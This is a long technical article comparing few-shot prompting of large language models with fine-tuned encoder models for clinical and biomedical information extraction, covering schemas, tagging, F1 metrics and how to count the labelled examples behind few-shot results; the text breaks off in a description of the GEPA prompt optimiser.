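# Few-shot prompting compared with fine-tuned models on information extraction

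## Extraction tasks, fine-tuning and prompting

Information extraction turns free text, such as news stories, research abstracts or doctors' notes, into structured records that follow a fixed list of types. The records usually go into a database, where software can count, sort and compare them. Most current extraction systems use language models, which developers adapt to a task in two main ways. They can fine-tune a model by updating its weights on examples that people have annotated by hand, or they can leave the weights unchanged and put instructions, often with a few worked examples, in the model's input. Since OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have often claimed that a large general model with a handful of examples in its prompt does as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands.

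A clinical note might contain the sentence "Patient takes coumadin 5 mg and aspirin 81 mg daily." Coumadin is a brand name of warfarin, a blood thinner. A table of this patient's medicines would have two rows, one pairing coumadin with 5 mg and the other pairing aspirin with 81 mg. Software usually builds such a table in two steps.

### Entities, relations and the schema

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the spans, or unbroken stretches of text, that name things of given types. If the types are Drug and Dose, the sentence contains four entities: the drugs "coumadin" and "aspirin", and the doses "5 mg" and "81 mg". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, point out two difficulties. A system has to decide where each name begins and ends as well as what type it has, and the same string can have several types. "Washington", for example,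 may be a person, a sports team, a city or a government. Clinical shorthand is even more ambiguous. "Pt" can stand for patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time, among other things.

Relation extraction (RE) means deciding which relation, if any, a text expresses between two entities. Here the only relation of interest links a dose to its drug. It holds between "5 mg" and "coumadin" and between "81 mg" and "aspirin", but not between "81 mg" and "coumadin".

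Both steps depend on a schema, the list of entity and relation types together with the rules for applying them. Medical knowledge alone cannot settle whether "5 mg" is a dose, for instance, because schemas differ. In 2009 the organisers of i2b2, a shared challenge in clinical text processing, asked for six fields, which *An annotation and modeling schema for prescription regimens* lists as medication names, doses, routes, frequencies, durations and reasons. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, followed that schema with small changes and recorded "325 mg" as the dose of an aspirin prescription. The 2018 n2c2 challenge has a separate type for strength. *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance* gives "5 mg" as an example of a strength and "1" as an example of a dosage. *Extracting Drug Names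 and Associated Attributes From Discharge Summaries* makes the same distinction, defining dosage as the amount the patient takes, such as two tablets. A system that tagged "5 mg" as a dosage would therefore match the annotations of Agrawal and colleagues but contradict those of n2c2.

Schemas also differ on what to leave out. Agrawal and colleagues used two schemas on notes from the same collection. Under one, annotators kept drugs the patient was allergic to and marked them as neither active nor discontinued. For the other task, the researchers told the model to ignore allergies.

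### Fine-tuning an encoder model

An encoder model is a language model that takes in a whole text and outputs a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the prototype. Most encoder models have well under a billion weights. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) lists 100 million for PubMedBERT-base, an encoder trained on biomedical articles, and 175 billion for GPT-3. Developers first pretrain an encoder model by hiding some of the words in large amounts of unannotated text and training the model to predict them. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples, each a text paired with its correct output.

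Since the encoder outputs one vector per token, developers recast NER as a decision about every token. In the usual scheme, BIO tagging, a B tag marks the first token of an entity, an I tag marks a later token inside it, and an O tag marks a token outside any entity. B and I tags also carry the entity type, so *t* types need 2*t* + 1 tags. Drug and Dose need five, and the example sentence looks like this:

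| Token | Patient | takes | coumadin | 5 | mg | and | aspirin | 81 | mg | daily | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | O | B-Drug | B-Dose | I-Dose | O | B-Drug | B-Dose | I-Dose | O | O |

The word "daily" gets an O tag only because this schema has no type for frequency. The B tags separate adjacent entities. If a doctor wrote two drug names side by side with no comma, a scheme with only I and O tags would merge them into one.

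To predict the tags, developers add a single linear layer on top of the encoder. Write the tokens as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the whole sentence as $X$ and the encoder's vectors as $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The layer turns each $v_i$ into a probability for each of the five tags. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid X),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct tag of token $i$. The loss is large when the model gives the correct tag a low probability, and each training step shifts the weights of both the layer and the encoder so as to reduce it. Every token contributes a term. One annotated sentence of eleven tokens thus yields eleven corrections, five of them about tokens that belong to no entity.

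Encoders often split a rare word such as "coumadin" into several pieces, and *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) uses the vector of the first piece for the whole word. It also adds a conditional random field, which scores neighbouring tags jointly so that an invalid order, such as I-Dose straight after O, becomes unlikely. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues instead keep the plain layer and fine-tune a separate model for each entity type. *Multilingual Clinical NER for Diseases and Medications Recognition in Cardiology Texts* (2025) still applies the basic method, in this case to cardiology case reports, and then converts the tags back into annotated spans.

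For RE, the developer lists the candidate pairs of entities, so two drugs and two doses give four pairs, and trains a classifier to label each one. To mark the pair for the encoder, the developer can replace the two entities with placeholders, as in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2019). For the pair of coumadin and 5 mg, the input becomes "Patient takes DRUG DOSE and aspirin 81 mg daily." Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Information Extraction* that placeholders also help stop the model from memorising particular names. A linear layer predicts the relation from the vector of a special token that the encoder puts at the front of every input. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) kept the original words and put marker tokens around the two entities. They built their training pairs directly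 from the annotations, pairing every drug with every symptom in a note and labelling a pair positive if the annotators had linked the two and negative if not.

In a complete pipeline, the classifier works on the tagger's output. If the tagger misses "81 mg", the classifier never receives a pair containing it, and the aspirin row of the table has no dose. The n2c2 organisers therefore set relation extraction as two subtasks, one in which systems receive the correct entities and one in which they must find the entities themselves. Scores from the two are not comparable.

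### The null class

Two of the four pairs in the example, coumadin with 81 mg and aspirin with 5 mg, have no relation. They belong to the null class, which consists of inputs with nothing to extract. In NER, these are sentences without any entity of the given types, such as "Patient denies chest pain" when the types are Drug and Dose.

Null inputs are often the majority. About 80% of the examples in TACRED, a large relation dataset of news and web text, are labeled "no relation", according to Jurafsky and Martin. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that up to half the sentences in a standard set of biomedical abstracts with disease annotations name no disease. Clinical relations can be much sparser. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* reports that annotators linked only 5.3% of drug mentions in the n2c2 training notes to an adverse event. Developers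 therefore have to include null inputs in the training data. Katz and colleagues kept notes without any adverse event when they trained their tagger, so that the training data would also include text in which every tag is O.

### In-context learning

In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer writes a prompt, and a large language model continues it. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues break the prompt into an overall instruction ("List the drugs mentioned in the following sentences."), a short phrase that introduces each sentence, and a closing cue for the answer, such as "Drugs:". The developer can add demonstrations, which are labelled examples in the same format, between the instruction and the sentence of interest. A prompt with *k* demonstrations is called *k*-shot, or zero-shot if it has none.

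A two-shot prompt for the coumadin sentence might start with the instruction, then give "Started lisinopril 10 mg" with the answer "lisinopril" and "Patient denies chest pain" with the answer "none". The coumadin sentence comes last, followed by the cue but no answer. Ideally, the model then generates "coumadin, aspirin". The developer can use the same demonstrations for every input or, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did, have software pick the examples most similar to each new sentence from a larger pool.

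A prompted model outputs a string of text, but the task calls for spans, so another program has to convert one into the other. Agrawal and colleagues call this program a resolver. For the note "switched Advil for Tylenol", the model might output "Tylenol and Advil", which the resolver splits into a list of two drug names. Finding their positions requires searching the original sentence, which can fail in ways that a token tagger avoids by design. The model may generate "warfarin" where the note has "coumadin", which is the same drug but matches no span. If the note prescribes 5 mg of two different drugs, the string "5 mg" matches two places. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues raised the probability of tokens that occur in the input sentence, then discarded any answer that still matched nothing in it. Agrawal and colleagues relied on the demonstration to show the model the format they wanted,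 which leaves the resolver less to clean up.

A prompt can be used to extract relations one entity pair at a time or all together. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues named both entities in the prompt and had the model complete it with a word for the relation, which takes one query per pair. They also mapped each label in the schema to an ordinary word, so that a dataset's code for "no interaction" becomes "none". Agrawal and colleagues had the model write out each medication with its attributes in a single pass. For the coumadin sentence, that output would be the pharmacist's two rows, with NER and RE done together.

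Prompting makes it easier to change the schema. If the hospital decides that it also wants frequencies, the developer of a prompted system edits the instruction and the demonstrations. The developer of a fine-tuned tagger needs notes with the frequencies marked, and then has to train the model again.

### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators score both kinds of system against an answer key, the human annotations for a set of test texts, often called the gold standard. In NER the unit is the whole entity, so an output counts as correct only if its type and, under strict matching, its exact boundaries agree with the key. A correct output is a true positive (TP), an output that is not in the key is a false positive (FP), and an item in the key that the system failed to output is a false negative (FN). Precision, the share of outputs that are correct, and recall, the share of the key that the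 system found, follow from these counts, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, lies closer to the lower of the two, so a system needs both to be high to score well. Katz and colleagues note that in drug safety, low precision overwhelms clinicians with false alarms, while low recall leaves patients on drugs that are harming them.

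Suppose that a handful of test notes contain ten drugs and four doses, and that a system produces these counts:

| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dose | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Pooled | 9 | 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Micro-F1, calculated from the pooled counts, is 0.69. Macro-F1, the plain average of the scores for each type, is (0.80 + 0.33) / 2, or 0.57, for the same system and outputs. Micro-F1 is higher because drugs are more numerous and the system is good at them, whereas macro-F1 gives the four doses as much weight as the ten drugs. Comparing one system's micro-F1 with another's macro-F1 therefore does not show which system is better.

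Neither average gives credit for correctly predicting nothing, since none of the formulas counts true negatives. This is useful because a classifier that output "no relation" for every pair in TACRED would be right about 80% of the time but would never find a relation, so its recall and F1 would be zero. For the same reason, RE evaluations usually leave the null class out of the pool. If the null class is included and each pair has one label, every mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. Null inputs still affect the score through false positives, when a system outputs an entity or a relation where the key has none.

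### What labels cost

In specialised fields, few people are qualified to label data, and clinical annotation guidelines often run to several pages. Katz and colleagues had two pharmacy students read 1,085 primary care notes together and agree on the doubtful cases, with a supervising pharmacist on call. The students first needed training to recognise adverse drug events, because their task included spotting events that the doctor who wrote the note had not suspected. Agrawal and colleagues used a similar process for 105 short snippets. Two annotators with medical backgrounds worked out the schema on a shared set of examples, labelled every snippet independently, and then met to reconcile their answers.

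Privacy law and hospital policy add to the expense. Few clinical collections are public, and those that are have restrictive licences, so datasets tend to be small and scattered across institutions. Jurafsky and Martin call labelling a large training set for relations "extremely expensive" and add that the resulting models generalise poorly to other genres of text, so a hospital cannot count on another's annotations to work for its own notes. In the n2c2 training set, annotators marked more than 16,000 drug mentions in 303 discharge summaries, along with strengths, routes, frequencies and reasons. A team that wanted the equivalent for radiology reports, or for notes in Portuguese, would have to start again, and a prompt with five demonstrations might save that labour.

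## Four claims about replacing training data

### GPT-3 and the 32-example reply

The case for saving that labour began with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on more than two dozen datasets, including question answering, translation and reading comprehension, giving it between zero and about a hundred demonstrations. They compared its scores with the best published results, which mostly came from models fine-tuned on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, and none of the datasets tested named entity recognition or relation extraction.

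GPT-3 was sometimes ahead of fine-tuned models and sometimes far behind. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 71.2% correctly without looking anything up. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction, the 11-billion-parameter T5, scored 60.5%. On DROP, where the questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage, GPT-3 had an F1 of 36.5, against 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system. On high-school English exams, it got 46.8% right, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues presented prompting as a trade-off in which the developer gives up some benchmark accuracy but needs far fewer labels.

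SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, gave the clearest comparison with encoder models. With 32 demonstrations per task, or 256 in all, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an encoder fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

Four months later, Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, replied with a model about 785 times smaller. They started from ALBERT, an encoder with 223 million weights, and gave it 32 labelled examples per task. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), turns each task into a fill-in-the-blank question, since encoders pretrain on filling in blanks. To classify a restaurant review, for example, the developer appends "It was ___" and reads the answer from the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The training then has three stages:

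1. For each wording of the question, fine-tune several copies of the encoder on the labelled examples.
2. Have all the copies together assign label probabilities to unlabelled texts, of which Schick and Schütze supplied up to 20,000 per task.
3. Train one ordinary classifier on those machine-labelled texts.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several rounds, with more texts each time. PET averaged 74.0 and iPET 75.4. These averages combine the accuracies below with a second metric on CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD.

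| SuperGLUE task | GPT-3, 32 labels in prompt | iPET, trained on 32 labels | BERT-Large, full training set | Best fine-tuned, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause or effect) | 92.0 | 90.8 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD (fill a gap in a text) | 90.2 | 85.4 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 88.4 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
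| CB (does one text imply another) | 75.6 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| MultiRC (judge candidate answers) | 30.5 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| WiC (same word sense or not) | 49.4 | 49.3 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average | 71.8 | 75.4 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 came within three points of the best system on COPA and ReCoRD. On WiC, neither GPT-3 nor iPET did better than chance, so 32 labeled examples were too few for either method on that task.

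Both papers predate models that accept long inputs. GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited it to between 10 and 100 demonstrations. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave up to 500 demonstrations to models that accept at least 32,000 tokens. The two earlier papers also answer different questions, which people still confuse. Brown and colleagues compared 32 labels per task with 125,000 labels in total, while Schick and Schütze compared 32 with 32, so the second comparison does not refute the first.

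### The claims as inequalities

Let $F(n)$ be the test score of a model fine-tuned on $n$ labelled examples, and $P(n)$ the test score of a prompted model whose developer had $n$ labelled examples in total. Let $N$ be the size of the full training set, with $n$ much smaller than $N$. Let $\tau$ be the lowest score that a particular use can tolerate. Finally, let $S(n, m)$ be the score of a small model trained on $m$ texts that a prompted model labelled, using $n$ human labels as its guide. People who say that prompting can replace training data may mean any of these:

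| Claim | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Equal labels: prompting does at least as well as fine-tuning on the same labels | $P(n) \ge F(n)$ |
| Full data: prompting with few labels matches fine-tuning on all of them | $P(n) \ge F(N)$ |
| Good enough: prompting meets the needs of a stated use | $P(n) \ge \tau$ |
| Labeller: a prompted model can write the training data for a small one | $S(n, m) \ge F(N)$ |

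To support the equal-labels claim, a researcher has to give both systems the same examples and repeat the comparison over several random draws, because results from small training sets vary. Schick and Schütze trained PET on three different draws of 32 examples, and its average score across three tasks was 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6 for the respective draws. GPT-3 averaged 65.4 on the same tasks, so it beat PET on one draw and lost on the other two. The result also holds only for the *n* tested, since a fine-tuned model may overtake at some larger number of labels, called the crossover point. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested extraction by giving GPT-3 and several encoders the same 100 labels, and the encoders won.

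Testing the full-data claim requires comparing prompted models with one fine-tuned on the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues did this on four NER datasets: news, social media posts, restaurants and films. With hundreds of demonstrations, nearly all the language models they tested matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT model. The claim fails in *PVminerLLM* (2026), which covers extraction from text written by patients, where open models scored far higher after fine-tuning than with two demonstrations.

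More labels seldom hurt a fine-tuned model, so $F(N)$ is normally at least as high as $F(n)$. A prompted model that satisfies the full-data claim therefore satisfies the equal-labels claim too. The reverse does not follow. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled notes and wants to know how well it could have done with 50. It measures these F1 scores (the numbers are invented):

| System | Human labels | F1 |
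|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 50 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 50 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 2,000 | 0.88 |
| Encoder trained on 1,950 notes labelled by the prompted model | 50 | 0.79 |

At 50 labels, prompting scores 0.13 higher than the fine-tuned encoder, so the equal-labels claim holds. It scores 0.14 lower than the encoder trained on the full dataset, so the full-data claim fails. Researchers could accurately report from the same table that prompting beats fine-tuning or that it falls well short, depending on which comparison they use. A hospital that has already paid for its 2,000 labels should use the encoder, while one with 50 labels and no money for more should use prompting.

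Published results on biomedical NER are similarly split. Ye and Mitchell (2026) found that recent language models are narrowing the gap with BERT-type models but have not closed it, and that they do best when data are scarce. *Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that careful prompts can steer general models to outperform fine-tuned ones. Without a label count for each side, that could mean prompted models do better when both sides have the same number of labels, or that they do better even when the other model is fine-tuned on the full training set.

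The good-enough claim can be tested without a fine-tuned model, but it requires a threshold, $\tau$, which people who make the claim often leave out. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of extraction in materials science, notes that large commercial models with engineered prompts are often simpler and more accessible than fine-tuned ones. That is a good reason to choose a prompted model that meets $\tau$, but it is not evidence that the model meets it. The threshold need not be an F1 score. If a pharmacist will check every extracted drug, for example, the system can tolerate false positives, and the hospital should set a minimum for recall.

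One natural threshold is the level at which trained annotators agree with one another. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, researchers gave three language models the same guidelines as the human annotators, and the models fell short of that level. On one set of English texts, the annotators marked 682 entities and a GPT model marked 1,262. Even if the model had found all 682, its precision against the human annotations would have been at most 0.54 and its F1 at most 0.70.

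The table gives the demanding version of the labeller claim, in which machine-written labels replace the full human set. A developer might settle for $S(n, m) > F(n)$, which means only that the machine's labels add something to the human ones. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model with 100 human-labelled sentences per domain and trained BERT on the labels that model generated for 2,000 more. BERT then outscored the prompted model by over five F1 points. But their five domains have only 100 or 200 human-labelled training sentences each, so this result cannot show whether the machine's labels would match thousands of human ones.

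### What every replacement claim assumes

All four claims depend on the same five premises. If any premise is false, the inequality may hold formally but still mislead anyone who relies on it.

Researchers must count every label that a few-shot method uses. Brown and colleagues put 32 demonstrations in each SuperGLUE prompt, but on six of the eight tasks they drew a new random 32 from the training set for every test question. That probably made little difference, because the GPT-3 team told Schick and Schütze that the exact choice of examples hardly affected the scores. Changing the examples matters much more when software picks the ones most similar to each test item. This method scored higher than one fixed set of demonstrations in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but they point out that it needs a far larger labelled pool. A retrieved 100-shot prompt may therefore depend on thousands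 of labels, which makes it weak evidence for the full-data claim. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) would also count every example that a developer used to choose the prompt or the settings, to separate true few-shot results from tuned ones.

A fair comparison needs a strong fine-tuned baseline. Schick and Schütze also trained ALBERT in the ordinary way, without fill-in-the-blank questions, on the same 32 labels. It averaged 43.0 on three tasks, compared with 66.6 for PET and 65.4 for GPT-3. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary method would have reported that prompting won by 22 points. The choice of baseline also matters for the full-data claim on SuperGLUE, where GPT-3 beats BERT-Large by about 3 points but loses to the best fine-tuned system by 17. When fine-tuning wins, the prompted system needs the same scrutiny. *Universal NER v2*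 deliberately used no prompt engineering and expects that it would raise the models' scores.

For the score to be valid, a higher number must reflect better extraction for the purpose at hand. The 1,262 entities in the GPT model's output are a useful test of this. The researchers suspect that many were generic references to organisations, which would be real errors because the schema excludes them. But they also suggest using language models to find mistakes in the human annotations. If some of the extra entities are names that the annotators overlooked, the model loses points for correct extractions.

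The test data must be unseen. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark texts from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. For three reading-comprehension datasets, they found the passages in the training data but not the questions and answers. This distinction matters for extraction because many standard datasets consist of published abstracts, which may be in any large model's training data. Training on an abstract gives a model some background, while training on its annotations could give it the answers.

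Finally, the result must transfer to the task at hand. No SuperGLUE task requires a system to list every drug in a note, mark exactly where each drug name starts and ends, or return nothing when the note names no drug. Even within SuperGLUE, GPT-3 came second on the public leaderboard for one task and scored at chance on another, so its average would have been a poor guide to its performance on another task of the same kind, let alone on extraction.

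## Counting the labelled examples behind a few-shot result

The inequalities for the four claims depend on $n$, the total number of labelled examples available to the developer of a prompted system. Researchers usually report $k$, the number of demonstrations in each prompt. The two numbers are equal only if the developer chose the prompt without using any other labels and then used the same $k$ demonstrations for every test text. Many published systems do not meet one or both of these conditions.

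The label budget $B$ counts everything. Let $D_{\text{fit}}$ be the labelled examples that the system uses directly: the training set of a fine-tuned model, or the demonstrations of a prompted one together with the pool they come from. Let $D_{\text{sel}}$ be the labelled examples that the developer used to choose among prompts, models or settings. Then

$$B = |D_{\text{fit}} \cup D_{\text{sel}}|.$$

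An example used for both purposes counts once. Test examples don't count if the developer uses them only to score the finished system.

### Multi-distribution, tuned and true few-shot

Perez and colleagues found that researchers use "few-shot learning" for three settings, which differ in what other labels the developer has. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer has a few labels for the target task and many for related tasks, such as one example of a new relation and thousands of sentences labelled with other relations. In tuned few-shot learning, the model receives a few examples of the target task, but the developer picks the prompt and settings by scoring candidates on a large validation set from the same task. In true few-shot learning, the developer has no other labels and must make every choice using the few examples.

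Perez and colleagues put GPT-3 in the tuned group because Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to raise its validation accuracy. Even a zero-shot result can depend on labels. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP reached high "zero-shot" accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after its developers tuned the prompts and category names on 1.28 million labelled training images.

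What separates the settings is how well the developer can estimate one quantity. Let $\mathcal{A}$ stand for everything the developer decides, including the model, the prompt and the settings, and let $R$ stand for whatever is left to chance, such as the order of the demonstrations. The expected loss is

$$\mathrm{EL}(\mathcal{A}, R) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{val}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}}, R);\, D_{\text{val}}\big)\Big].$$

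This quantity is the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on fresh examples, averaged over many small training sets, with a new system built from each. The developer wants the $\mathcal{A}$ with the lowest average loss. A large validation set gives a direct estimate. Without one, the developer has to estimate it from the few training examples, and Perez and colleagues tested two ways of doing so.

Cross-validation with five examples works as follows for each candidate prompt:

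1. Hold out one example and put the other four in the prompt.
2. Record the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the held-out answer.
3. Repeat until each example has had its turn, and average the five losses.

The developer then keeps the prompt with the lowest average. Minimum description length (MDL) uses the examples in sequence instead. The model predicts the first answer with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on up to the fifth with four. The name comes from data compression, since a model that predicts the labels well can encode them in fewer bits. If the examples fall into $K$ equal parts $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the two criteria differ only in what the model has seen before it predicts part $k$:

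$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{all except } k}, R);\, D_k\big), \qquad \mathrm{MDL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{1}, \dots, D_{k-1}, R);\, D_k\big).$$

Neither formula can add information that five examples lack. If one prompt is right 70% of the time and another 60%, with independent errors, the better prompt scores higher on five examples only about half the time. The two tie about a quarter of the time, and the worse prompt scores higher the remaining quarter. On 400 examples, the better prompt scores higher more than 99% of the time.

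### What true few-shot selection costs

Perez and colleagues measured the loss on LAMA, a benchmark in which the model completes factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". For each of 41 relations, they collected up to 16 wordings of the prompt, 12 on average. They gave five examples per relation to nine models, ranging from a relative of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and averaged the results over all 120 orders of the examples. They then compared the prompt that each criterion selected with the average candidate and with the best one, which they identified from held-out accuracy.

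The selected prompts scored an average of 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. For every size, selection had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was 40% worse than the average one in about 5% of cases. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not consistently improve results in the models small enough to test, and neither did more computation. Results were similar on three classification tasks, although the developer there had only three or four prompts to choose from.

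The 5 to 7 point loss is probably a slight overestimate, because the best prompt was chosen and scored on the same held-out items, so its measured accuracy was partly luck. LAMA tests whether a model remembers facts, not whether it can find them in a text, and the models date from 2021 or earlier.

Fine-tuning on few examples raises the same problem. ADAPET, a simplified successor to PET, fine-tunes ALBERT on 32 examples per task, and its developers used validation scores to decide when to stop training and what share of words to mask. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of those two settings on four different sets of 32 examples. The averages on SuperGLUE's validation data were:

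| How ADAPET's settings were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best combination by validation score | 77.2 |
| Mean of all 16 combinations | 73.9 |
| MDL on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Worst combination by validation score | 69.4 |

Both criteria did slightly worse than picking settings at random. The published scores were 77.3 for ADAPET, 76.8 for iPET and 74.1 for PET, so ADAPET loses its lead over the two older methods without its validation labels. That ranking is uncertain because ADAPET's true few-shot scores have a standard deviation of two to three points across training sets, and Perez and colleagues doubt that the developers of the older methods worked without validation labels either. They also advise against borrowing settings, such as prompts, from earlier work on the same benchmark, because other people's labels helped to choose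 them.

### Demonstration pools

Retrieving the nearest examples for each test text also increases the number of labelled examples used, but this increase is easier to miss. Each prompt in a "10-shot" system contains ten demonstrations, but those ten change from one prompt to the next.

Consider a team that wants to extract disease names from research abstracts. The numbers are invented. The team has 2,600 labelled abstracts as a pool, another 400 as a development set, and a separate test set. It could build any of these systems:

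| System | Demonstrations per prompt | Label budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed examples, one prompt written in advance | 10 | 10 |
| Ten nearest examples from a random 100 | 10 | 100 |
| The same random 100 in every prompt | 100 | 100 |
| Ten fixed examples, best of 12 prompts on the development set | 10 | 410 |
| Ten nearest examples from the whole pool | 10 | 2,600 |
| Ten nearest from the whole pool, best of 12 prompts on the development set | 10 | 3,000 |
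| Encoder fine-tuned on the pool, with the development set deciding when to stop | none | 3,000 |

Five of the seven systems are 10-shot, but the number of labelled examples they need ranges from 10 to 3,000. A prompt with 100 fixed, randomly chosen abstracts contains more examples than one with ten retrieved from a pool of 2,600, but it needs 26 times fewer labels. The fixed prompt should be compared with an encoder fine-tuned on the same 100 abstracts, and retrieval from the whole pool with an encoder fine-tuned on all 2,600.

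Labels on abstracts the retriever never selects should still count, because nobody knows which abstracts it will pick until the test texts arrive, so the annotators have to label the whole pool beforehand. They could instead wait, let the retriever search unlabelled abstracts, and label only what it picks. For a handful of test texts, however, labelling ten neighbours for each takes longer than extracting the names from the text itself. Waiting saves work only when many test texts share the same neighbours.

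Retrieval often raises scores substantially. Ge, Das and colleagues (*Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*, 2025) tested GPT-4 on five biomedical datasets, with demonstrations drawn at random or by searching the annotated training set. The simplest search method, TF-IDF, scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight.

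| Dataset | 5 random | 20 random | 5 retrieved with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI (diseases in abstracts) | 46.9 | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 78.0 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| MIMIC-III (clinical notes) | 63.6 | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Med-Mentions (medical concepts) | 37.5 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Reddit-Impacts (effects of opioid use) | 27.6 | 37.7 | 28.5 |

On the first three datasets, five retrieved examples beat twenty random ones by 5 to 8 points of F1. A plausible reason is that the same terms recur across biomedical abstracts. If the test abstract is about cystic fibrosis, a large pool is likely to contain others on the same disease, with the name's boundaries already marked according to the schema. A pool of 100 is much less likely to contain one.

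The results in the random columns also depend on many labelled examples. Ge and colleagues gave the model the six most frequent words for each entity type, counted over annotated data, and a summary of the model's mistakes on training texts. The scores are evidence that retrieval helps a prompted model when a labelled training set is available, but they do not measure what GPT-4 can do with five labels.

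Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, proposed fixing the number of labels first. Their method, vote-k, starts from about 3,000 unlabelled texts and picks a small, varied set that is similar to many of the others. Annotators label only that set, and the retriever draws examples only from it. Across ten datasets, vote-k beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points with 100 labels and 5.8 points with 18, which is few enough to fit in every prompt. On six of the ten, 18 labels chosen by vote-k did better than 100 random ones.

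A fixed random set of 100 examples is therefore a fair but probably weak use of 100 labels. None of the ten datasets is an NER or RE task, but one is close, since it requires filling in a customer's requirements from a dialogue. On that dataset, vote-k raised accuracy from 47.2% to 51.4% at 100 labels. Su and colleagues also tuned vote-k's two main settings in preliminary experiments, so a strict count would include the labels used for that tuning.

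The pool of examples need not have human labels. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) starts with one-shot relation extraction, in which the model gets a single labelled sentence per relation, and adds four or nine more examples per relation. A language model wrote some of the added examples, and a search over 2.3 million unlabelled sentences found the others by matching the grammatical path between the two entities. With the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B, F1 on a few-shot version of TACRED rose from 22.0 to 27.6. With Gemma3-12B, extra examples never helped. The demonstrations needed only one human label per relation, but the researchers also used labelled development data to tune the settings.

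### Prompts refined by hand or by software

A developer who writes a prompt, checks its output on 200 labelled notes, adds a sentence about dosages and checks again has spent 200 labels, even if the final prompt contains no demonstration. Software can now run this loop, and the most common kind, the automatic prompt optimiser, uses labels in two places. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, works like this:

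1. The developer splits the labelled data into a feedback set and a validation set.
2. The model runs the current prompt on a small batch from the feedback set.
3. A second model receives the outputs, the scores and any written feedback on what went wrong, and drafts a revised prompt.
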